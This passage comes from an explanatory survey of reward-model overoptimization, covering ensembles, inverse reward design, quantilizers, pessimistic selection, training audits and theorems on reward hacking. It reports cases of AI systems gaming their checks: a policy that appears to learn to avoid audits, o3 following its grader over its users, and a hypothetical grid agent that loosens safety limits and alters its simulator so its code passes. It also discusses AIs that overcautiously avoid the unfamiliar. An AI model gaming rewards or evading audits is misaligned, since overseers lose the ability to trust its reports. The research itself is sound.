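Here σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between them. In the earlier example of a thousand equally good summaries, a model with errors of one point overrated the top-scoring summary by about 3.2 points. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 1.4 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging five models reduces it only to 2.3, and adding more models cannot bring it below 2.0.

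Correlations this high are realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A panel of J models with average error correlation ρ is as informative as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the first five alone to 1.96.

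All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much the same in October. When several of its 15 models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

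### Combining the scores

Developers combine reward models in three main ways. They take the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. The table applies each rule to three invented answers, with the penalty set at half the variance.

| Answer | True reward | Five models' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
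| A | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| C | 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One model badly overrates answer B, so averaging ranks B above A, while the two more conservative rules do not. But all three rules rank the worthless answer C first, because every model overrates it equally.

Thomas Coste and co-authors tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger gold model in place of the true reward. Each ensemble contained five small reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

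When the team picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher when some labels were flipped. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimization entirely, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

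Results on human comparisons were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of a language model, using different random seeds and different samples of the same text collection. They trained five reward models from each version. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. Reward models from the same pretrained version tended to overrate the same answers, which those from other versions rated lower.

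Ensembles whose members came from different pretrained copies therefore worked better. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, a mixed ensemble's choice beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one copy and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the tested models' errors. A separate language model's judgments also favored the ensembles' results, but they showed more overoptimization.

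Even in mixed ensembles, the reward models shared errors. Only about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against a mixed ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Training the policy for summary quality doubled the length of its summaries, and training it for factual accuracy made it leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is Levins's false agreement, in which several models give the same result because of a quirk they share.

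The difference from Coste's results may come from the kind of error involved. Changing the random seed helps with errors that vary between seeds, which may matter more for small models trained on noisy labels, but not with errors that every seed produces.

### Values that come from pretraining

To see what reward models have in common, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading open models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

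The team also had the models rank more than 7,000 topics that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models, but 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. So two reward models put a random pair of topics in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time. Some of the difference between the models and the human ranking may not be model error, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and answered a slightly different question. But some of the departures that the models share are hard to justify. For example, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that labellers reject.

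In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in the original language models before any reward training.

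The researchers then trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. In the run they followed most closely, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off. In other runs, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

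Five reward models built on Llama could agree that "freedom" beats "love" because of a bias they inherited from Llama, not because of the labellers' preferences. Including reward models built on other base models would expose disagreement between the families, and averaging their scores would cancel some of the bias. But averaging the scores of two biased models gives the correct result only if the labellers' preference lies midway between them.

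### What mixing families leaves out

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested a mixed ensemble in reinforcement learning. The policy's reward was the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen-based reward model and one from a Llama-based one. Independent judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, which was worse than the 66.6% achieved with the Qwen-based model alone.

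Both reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons, and neither could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They gave about the same score to answers that accepted a user's false suggestion as to answers that didn't. Taking the lower of the two scores can't correct an error that both models make. The result comes from two training runs with models of one to two billion parameters, so it doesn't show that mixed ensembles usually do harm. More data helped considerably in the same experiments. When the policy picked the best of 64 answers, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward didn't support fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

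*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics using several evaluators together. Accuracy rose and then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) accounts for this pattern. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that the members' average reward would produce. That average equals the true reward if the members' errors cancel, but a bias they share remains in the average and the policy converges on it.

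A developer can't detect a bias shared by every model in an ensemble by checking whether the models disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. If every model scores an answer at 5, the answer may be worth 5, or it may be worth 0 and every model may be overrating it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. Developers need an outside measure of quality, but any errors in that measure look exactly like errors that the reward models share. Two outside measures solve the problem if their errors are unrelated, which is most plausible when the measures work in different ways, as a program that checks the answer and a separate judge model do.

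Their own test used five reward models to pick answers to mathematics problems. The ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The policy solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to tell the methods apart.

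### Building a more independent set

Levins added the genetic model because the first two both left genetics out. The same approach to reward models would be to identify what the ensemble's current members have in common and add one that lacks it. If they share a pretrained model, the new member should start from another. If they all learned from comparisons in which labellers favoured lists, the new member needs comparisons collected from other people or under other instructions. If labellers everywhere approve of confident false claims, no reward model trained on approval will be independent of that error, so the new member has to check facts by some other means.

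It may be worth accepting a less accurate member to get this independence. Suppose a developer has one reward model whose errors have a variance of 1. Averaging it with a near-copy, whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 with the first model's, reduces the variance only to 0.95. Averaging it with a model whose errors are independent reduces the variance further if the second model's error variance is below 2.8. This comparison assumes that the second model's errors average to zero, so it doesn't justify adding a model with a large bias.

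When the reward models in an ensemble are trained on different people's choices, they may score an answer differently because one of the models is wrong or because the people disagree about it. A variance penalty treats both cases alike, so a policy trained with it would learn to avoid answers that people disagree about as well as answers that a model may have scored wrongly.

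## Inverse reward design: trusting a reward only where it was tested

Ensembles are meant to make a score more accurate. Other methods assume that a score is reliable only for some behaviour, and build this range of validity into the AI system so that it relies less on the score elsewhere.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imagined engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a mobile robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she considers only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava. Because Alice never thought about lava, her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes the reward as written may drive into the lava.

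"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the reward Alice intended. The paper assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava.

### Inferring what the designer meant

The robot's belief about the intended reward follows from Bayes' rule:

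P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here w is a possible set of true weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. The designer stated the weights w̃ with the environment M̃ in mind. φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's route when it follows the stated reward in that environment, so w·φ̃ is the route's worth if w is the true set of weights. P(w) is the robot's prior belief about w, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have stated, so a route counts as evidence for w only if it is good compared with the alternatives.

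Suppose Alice's test map has an eight-step route over dirt and a five-step shortcut with three steps on grass. Each step loses 1 point. Alice had two rewards to choose from, one leading to each route, and she chose the one for the dirt route. Before seeing her choice, the robot assigns equal probability to grass having no extra penalty and to it having a penalty of 2 extra points per step. With no extra penalty, the dirt route would be worth −8 and the shortcut −5, so with β at 1, Alice would have chosen the dirt route's reward only 5% of the time. With the penalty, the shortcut would be worth −11, and she would have chosen the dirt route's reward 95% of the time. The robot therefore assigns 95% probability to grass having the extra penalty.

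Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava cancels out of the formula and the robot's belief about it doesn't change. Suppose the robot initially believed that each lava cell was equally likely to add −10, 0 or +10 points. On a new map it can take five steps, two of them on lava, or nine steps over dirt. The lava route is worth −5 on average and the detour −9, so a robot that maximizes the average will still cross the lava despite its uncertainty. In the worst case the lava route is worth −25, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

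Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot measured every terrain relative to lava, lava would have a known value of 0 and dirt would look risky. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features of the robot's route in the original environment worked best. They also found it much safer to assume the worst at each step separately than to assume a single worst case for the whole route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both approaches among the ways to compute a cautious policy.

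### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could sense lava, but the reward gave that reading an arbitrary weight. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain during training, but in the test one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally, and in the second version they headed for targets that both sensors read as targets.

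The harder versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava reading. Fitting the stated reward directly to those measurements gave much the same results as before. Every method did worse when the reward was instead attached to the labels of a classifier trained to identify each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label a lava cell as a target, which hid that the terrain was new.

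These results show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. The researchers simulated the designer, so they didn't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes assumed in the formula. The robot can also infer only rewards that it considered possible from the start. And it avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to solving this last problem would be to ask the designer follow-up questions.

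The paper doesn't apply this idea to reward models. If it were applied to them, the training comparisons would take the place of Alice's map, and a policy would distrust scores for outputs unlike any that people had compared. The calculation would be much harder, though. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the stated reward, the possible alternatives and the robot's way of planning are all known. Calculating Z̃ exactly requires working out how the robot would behave under every alternative, which for a language model would mean a separate training run for each.

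### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which needs no theory of the designer. It starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's main result, that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution.

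A quantilizer keeps the top fraction q of a distribution of actions and scales its probabilities up to total 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If costs are never negative, the expected cost can't grow by more than that factor either. Suppose a company's buyers place a disastrous order, costing $1 million, once in 100,000 decisions, for an expected cost of $10 per decision. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of their decisions has an expected cost of at most $1,000, which it reaches only if every disastrous order is in the top 1%.

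A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a divergence of only 0.0017 nats made an enormous error 100 million times as likely. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could make it at most 100 times as likely. Picking the best of n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the best of 100 has the same bound on harm as this quantilizer.

The bound weakens when an agent quantilizes many decisions separately and the harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps in a row, and people take each of them 1% of the time, so they complete the sequence once in a trillion attempts. If every step is in the top tenth by proxy reward, an agent that quantilizes each decision with q = 0.1 takes each step 10% of the time and completes the sequence once in a million attempts, a million times as often as people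 do. An agent that quantilized whole six-step plans would complete it at most once in 100 billion attempts. If each step instead did its own separate damage, quantilizing each decision would raise the total expected harm by at most a factor of ten.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the trade-off as a lower bound on true reward. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates the trusted actions by k on average. A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of those actions then gets a true reward of at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. If k is 0.1 and the top half, tenth and hundredth of actions have average proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the guaranteed true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −7. In this example, the guarantee is highest for the top tenth and falls sharply when the quantilizer is more selective.

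If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, the guarantee disappears. The trusted actions may be safe on average only because some have benefits that the proxy underrates, and a quantilizer may discard those actions.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on a flawed proxy. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary agents in all three tasks. Imitating all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in two tasks, including the only one where the guarantee applied, but the most selective quantilizer clearly beat imitation in the hopping task. So quantilizers avoided the worst behaviour, but most of their safety came from the demonstrations.

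### Pessimism and coverage

A trusted distribution also determines how much a reward model's test results can show. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a reward model whose average squared error is known for answers that the starting policy writes. They ask how close any method that uses this reward model can get to a better policy. The answer depends on coverage, which describes how often the starting policy already writes the better policy's answers. Their coefficient C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of

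(probability under the better policy) / (probability under the starting policy)

A large C means poor coverage. For example, C is 100 if the better policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives once in 100 attempts.

A good test result on typical answers guarantees very little about rare ones, because a small average error can include a large error on a rare answer. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the square root of the average squared error is 0.05. If all the error falls on one answer that the starting policy writes with probability 1/C, the error there is 0.05 × √C. That is 0.5 for an answer written once in 100 attempts, and 1, the whole scale, for one written once in 400. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases where it falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of that error.

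Another weakness of picking the best of n answers is that adding candidates makes it more likely that they include a badly overrated answer as well as a good one. The bound on the shortfall has one part that shrinks roughly as C/n and another that grows as the typical error times √n. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall itself grows as the second part does.

Their alternative is pessimistic, meaning that it gives less weight to scores that could be badly wrong. It rejects answers that score below a threshold and makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. With a KL penalty, by contrast, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under the pessimistic rule, generating more candidates can't push performance below a guaranteed level, and with the right setting that level is within a constant factor of the best possible. Finding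 that setting requires knowing both the coverage and the reward model's error, which developers rarely do.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it limits all unusual answers in the same way. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from each answer's score proportional to the network's prediction error. They trained this network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other sets.

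| Questions | Reward model, at its best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Other reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The figures are the share of chosen answers that were correct. With the penalty, choosing among 512 answers no longer did harm on GSM8K. On the other reasoning tasks, the reward model's scores were so misleading that ignoring them worked best. The combined method was only half as accurate there as the penalty alone, so the penalty didn't grow enough to offset how unreliable the scores had become.

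An answer can also look familiar and still be wrong. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required format. The penalty might have missed a wrong answer in the right format. Networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately were no better at picking correct answers, apparently because they could predict the features of unusual answers too.

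### Audits during training

Pessimism keeps a policy close to tested behaviour, but developers can also test new behaviour as the policy produces it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes an experiment that used a better but more resource-intensive measure of quality to check a random sample of the policy's outputs during training. For each checked output, the better score replaced the proxy score, and the policy received an extra penalty if the proxy had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance.

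The researchers varied how often they audited but kept the average fine constant. For each point of overrating above the tolerance, a policy might have a 2% chance of losing 50 points or a 20% chance of losing 5, an average loss of 1 point in both cases.

| Audit | Share of outputs checked | Fine per point | Wins against starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
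| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| No fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |

Language models from a separate family judged which outputs won. Rare, severe audits hardly helped, probably because a few heavily penalized outputs dominated each training update. Replacing the score without adding a penalty helped only a little, which suggests most of the benefit came from the penalties.

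Targeted audits checked outputs that the main reward model scored much higher than a second one did. They achieved the best result, but the improvement per audit was about the same as with random audits. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of outputs, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, which raised the share to 8.2%. A small excess of outputs also fell just below the threshold, which may mean the policy was learning to avoid audits. The evidence is weak, since the difference from random audits could be chance.

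Audits reduce what the policy gains by exploiting the reward model's errors, including errors in outputs that nobody had seen before training began, but they don't make the model's scores more accurate. A developer can therefore optimize further, provided that the auditor is still reliable in the extended range. In this experiment the auditor was a pair of larger reward models, so the outputs were checked against a better model of quality rather than by people. Auditing 20% of the outputs took about 61,000 checks, almost as many as the 64,832 human choices in the summarization dataset. Having people do the checks would be expensive, and they might be misled in the same way as the evaluators in earlier experiments.

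### Would an AI scientist stay within range?

All these methods need a developer to add the caution. Dearnaley argues in the blog post *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* that a sufficiently capable AI would add it itself. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most tasks, including scientific research.

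A scientist has to compare rival hypotheses and recognize when a model no longer applies. The Standard Model of particle physics covers nearly all known phenomena in principle, but chemists and biologists can't do the calculations it would require, so they use other models that each work only within limits. An AI that can do science must therefore handle such limits well. Dearnaley then assumes that the AI is a value learner, which tries to find out what people want and to act on its best current understanding. Its model of human preferences is also a scientific model, so the AI would avoid actions whose results fall outside the range where that model has been tested. It would also want to study people's preferences further to extend that range. On this view, overoptimization is an ordinary scientific mistake, and an AI that kept making it would be too poor a scientist to be very dangerous.

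Dearnaley is right that the statistical problem isn't special to human values. The robot in the lava experiments is a small value learner of this kind, and it avoids terrain its evidence doesn't cover. But competent scientists sometimes rely on models outside their range, as the economists Lucas criticized did. Other economists eventually corrected the mistake, as often happens in science, but an AI that acts on its model may do damage before anyone corrects the model.

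The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AI is a value learner. A policy trained to maximize a score may treat the score as its goal rather than as evidence about what people want. Such a policy could identify exactly where the score stops matching people's wishes and have no reason to change its behavior. OpenAI's o3 moved in this direction during training, increasingly following its grader over its users. Dearnaley accepts that the value-learner assumption is important, and confidently predicts disaster if people build an AGI with a utility function they wrote and fixed in advance.

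Even a value learner would have to know where its model stops working. Dearnaley concedes that the limits of even well-tested models are uncertain, because someone can nearly always invent a strange exception that the existing evidence doesn't rule out. With human preferences, researchers often have no better theory or independent instrument to reveal those limits, and where people have no settled preference, there may be nothing to measure. An AI that refused to act whenever it was unsure would be safe in many situations, but doing nothing is sometimes risky too, and like the robot that avoids gold, the AI would give up much of its usefulness.

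It is also unclear how to build such a learner. Dearnaley knew of no way to get all the required caution from a neural network alone with current training methods, and suggested combining networks with explicit statistics and other tools. In a later comment, Dearnaley pointed to evidence that sufficiently deep networks can come close to ideal Bayesian reasoning about the information in their prompts. A policy might therefore be capable of the reasoning, but it would still need an incentive to apply it to its own reward. Training against a fixed score doesn't provide that incentive, because the policy gets the same reward for an overrated output as for a good one with the same score.

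## Fixed objectives and capable agents: what theorems say about the limits of trust

An AI that treats its score as a goal can still serve people well if the score is nearly right for every possible output. Suppose the proxy reward is never more than ε away from the true reward. Let x̂ be the output with the highest proxy reward and x* the output with the highest true reward. Then

true(x̂) ≥ proxy(x̂) − ε ≥ proxy(x*) − ε ≥ true(x*) − 2ε

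The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no output has a higher proxy reward than x̂. So if every score is within 0.05 of the true reward, even a perfect optimizer of the proxy loses at most 0.1 in true reward. The bound also covers policies that choose at random among outputs, because errors of at most ε average to at most ε.

Goodhart's law is therefore a problem of generalization rather than approximation. A proxy fails badly under optimization only if it is badly wrong somewhere. Usually it is accurate where people tested it and badly wrong elsewhere.

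A small enough prediction error can do no harm. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a system that picks among candidates by their predicted usefulness. If each prediction is within ε of the true value, and the candidates' true values differ by more than 2ε, the system ranks them correctly and loses no value. Real predictors also have blind spots, where their errors have no limit. Once a predictor is otherwise accurate, these blind spots matter more than its average error.

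### Why a low average error isn't enough

Developers rarely know a reward model's largest error. They test it on a sample of outputs, which reveals its average error on outputs like those.

Huang and colleagues showed that a reward model with a small average error can still make a large error on a rare answer. If a reward model scores every answer correctly except a worthless one that it ranks first, a policy that maximizes the score will write that answer every time.

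A policy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best achievable reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reports that Fluri and colleagues, in a 2025 theory of the perils of optimizing learned rewards, divide regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable rewards. On that scale, the policy in this example has the maximum regret of 1.

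A low enough average error guarantees low regret if testing covers every possible answer. If every answer comes up in testing with probability at least p and the average error is e, no single error can exceed e/p, so regret can't exceed 2e/p. When the rarest answer comes up once in 10,000 attempts, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. But an answer of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance of appearing, comes up about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and no test could establish an average error low enough for that. Developers therefore have to limit how far the policy moves from tested answers, as the methods based on coverage do.

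### Proxies that never mislead

A proxy may only need to rank policies correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it favours one and the true reward favours the other. With an unhackable proxy, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

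If policies can act randomly, the second proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half of the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When policies can give actions any probabilities, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies. Nontrivial unhackable proxies exist for nearly any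 finite list of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original theorem needed one more technical condition.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and can't be safely optimized. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before deployment. They admit that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since it counts even tiny disagreements and ones that training would never find. A proxy within 0.001 of the truth everywhere can still be hackable, but a policy that maximizes it falls at most 0.002 short of the optimum. Hackability therefore shows that a proxy is imperfect but doesn't establish that it is dangerous.

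*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to models that predict what will happen next, and calculates how far ahead a planner can safely rely on one. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, the model's next-step probabilities are never off by more than δ, and the designer can tolerate the model and the world disagreeing by up to one point about which of two policies is better, then the planner can look about 1 + 1/√δ steps ahead. An error of 1% allows 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so planning roughly ten times as far takes a model 100 times as accurate. A physicist can similarly calculate how long the vacuum formula works for a falling ball. But δ is again the largest error anywhere, which a test on a sample doesn't reveal.

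### Looking for a definition that doesn't break

Some alignment researchers hope to avoid bad proxies by finding "True Names", mathematical definitions that still capture what people meant by a concept however hard someone optimizes against them. This goal is more ambitious than Potochnik's, which allows scientists to keep their idealizations permanently.

Suppose engineers worry that a device's radio emissions will reveal its internal signals. If they design the emissions to have zero correlation with those signals, an adversary might still extract information using more complicated statistics. If the emissions instead have zero mutual information with the signals, observing them doesn't change the probability of any internal signal, so no adversary can learn anything about the signals by analyzing the emissions alone. Like force and temperature, information began as a vague intuition and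 now has a definition that works very widely.

One objection is that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Engineers can reply that they always work to a tolerance, but a leak small enough to be useless to an ordinary eavesdropper might still be enough for a far more capable one.

A more serious objection is that the guarantee can fail when the adversary has a second source of information. Suppose the secret is a single 0 or 1, the radio signal is a random 0 or 1, and the device draws extra power whenever the two differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power draw reveals anything about the secret by itself, but an adversary who measures both can work it out. The definition of mutual information is still correct, but the engineers were wrong to apply it to the radio signal alone. A True Name therefore still needs a range of validity, but a proof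 that uses a True Name at least lists the conditions it depends on.

Human values may not have a True Name. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and some harm ratings seem not to reflect any settled preference. Supporters of the search for one reply that many subjects looked messy until someone found the right concepts. They also suggest defining a process that leads to what people value, instead of defining the values themselves. For example, competition between sellers who care about their reputations produces good nails without anyone writing a formula for a good nail. But this process fails if a manufacturer is clever enough to get around the market. Without a True Name, developers have to give an AI an incomplete description of what people want, so they need to know how incomplete it can safely be.

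### How much information a safe objective takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to answer this in bits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They imagine a designer who assigns each possible outcome a true reward between −1 and 1 and gives an agent a proxy reward. The agent learns everything about its environment, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards depend only on outcomes, so the theory doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person.

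Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, contemporary value, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. The second, primordial value, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows its environment but maximizes a reward chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They expect primordial value to be near zero and much lower than contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

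Their main theorem concerns the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. To keep expected performance at or above the threshold V, this information must be at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))] bits

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that such an agent gets. The attainability p is the probability that a capable agent could produce the outcome that is easiest to bring about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible.

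If V is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information about the true reward. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons provide at most 300,000 bits. With that much information, the same bound limits the agent's expected true reward to about 0.125. If each comparison has a 27% chance of being labeled wrong, it provides at most 0.16 bits, and all 300,000 provide at most about 48,000 bits.

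A simplified version of the proof shows where the million comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, but the designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which. The agent then produces whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward.

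For the result to be safe half of the time, the proxy's top-ranked option must be safe in about half of the million groups. If the designer knew nothing about a group, its top-ranked option would be safe 1% of the time, and raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information about that group. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the designer needs at least 2.33 bits for each of the million groups. The proxy therefore has to contain information about every group that might turn out to be the attainable one.

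Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

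### How strong the assumptions are

The required number of bits depends heavily on attainability, which nobody has measured. With V and b as before, the minimum is as follows.

| Chance of reaching the most attainable outcome | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 233,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 2 | 4.7 |

In the second row, 300,000 perfect labels would contain enough information to meet the bound, although meeting it doesn't guarantee safety.

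Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is far higher than any of these figures. For their software agent, an outcome is a record of everything it will observe. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. But finding a safe outcome takes much less information than describing one in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. If one in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to pick one out. Safe records could be extraordinarily rare if most conceivable records are meaningless noise, but a reward model that had learned to recognize noise wouldn't need separate information to reject each one.

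The theorem's most questionable assumption is that rewards are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that a blackout in one city is bad would learn nothing about a blackout in the next. Real reward models do generalize. One trained on Reddit summaries, for example, also judged summaries of news articles fairly well.

A second theorem allows for generalization by sorting outcomes into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and rewards in different categories are independent. The theorem then uses the attainability of a category instead of that of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes may all be attainable in the same environments, in which case a category is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

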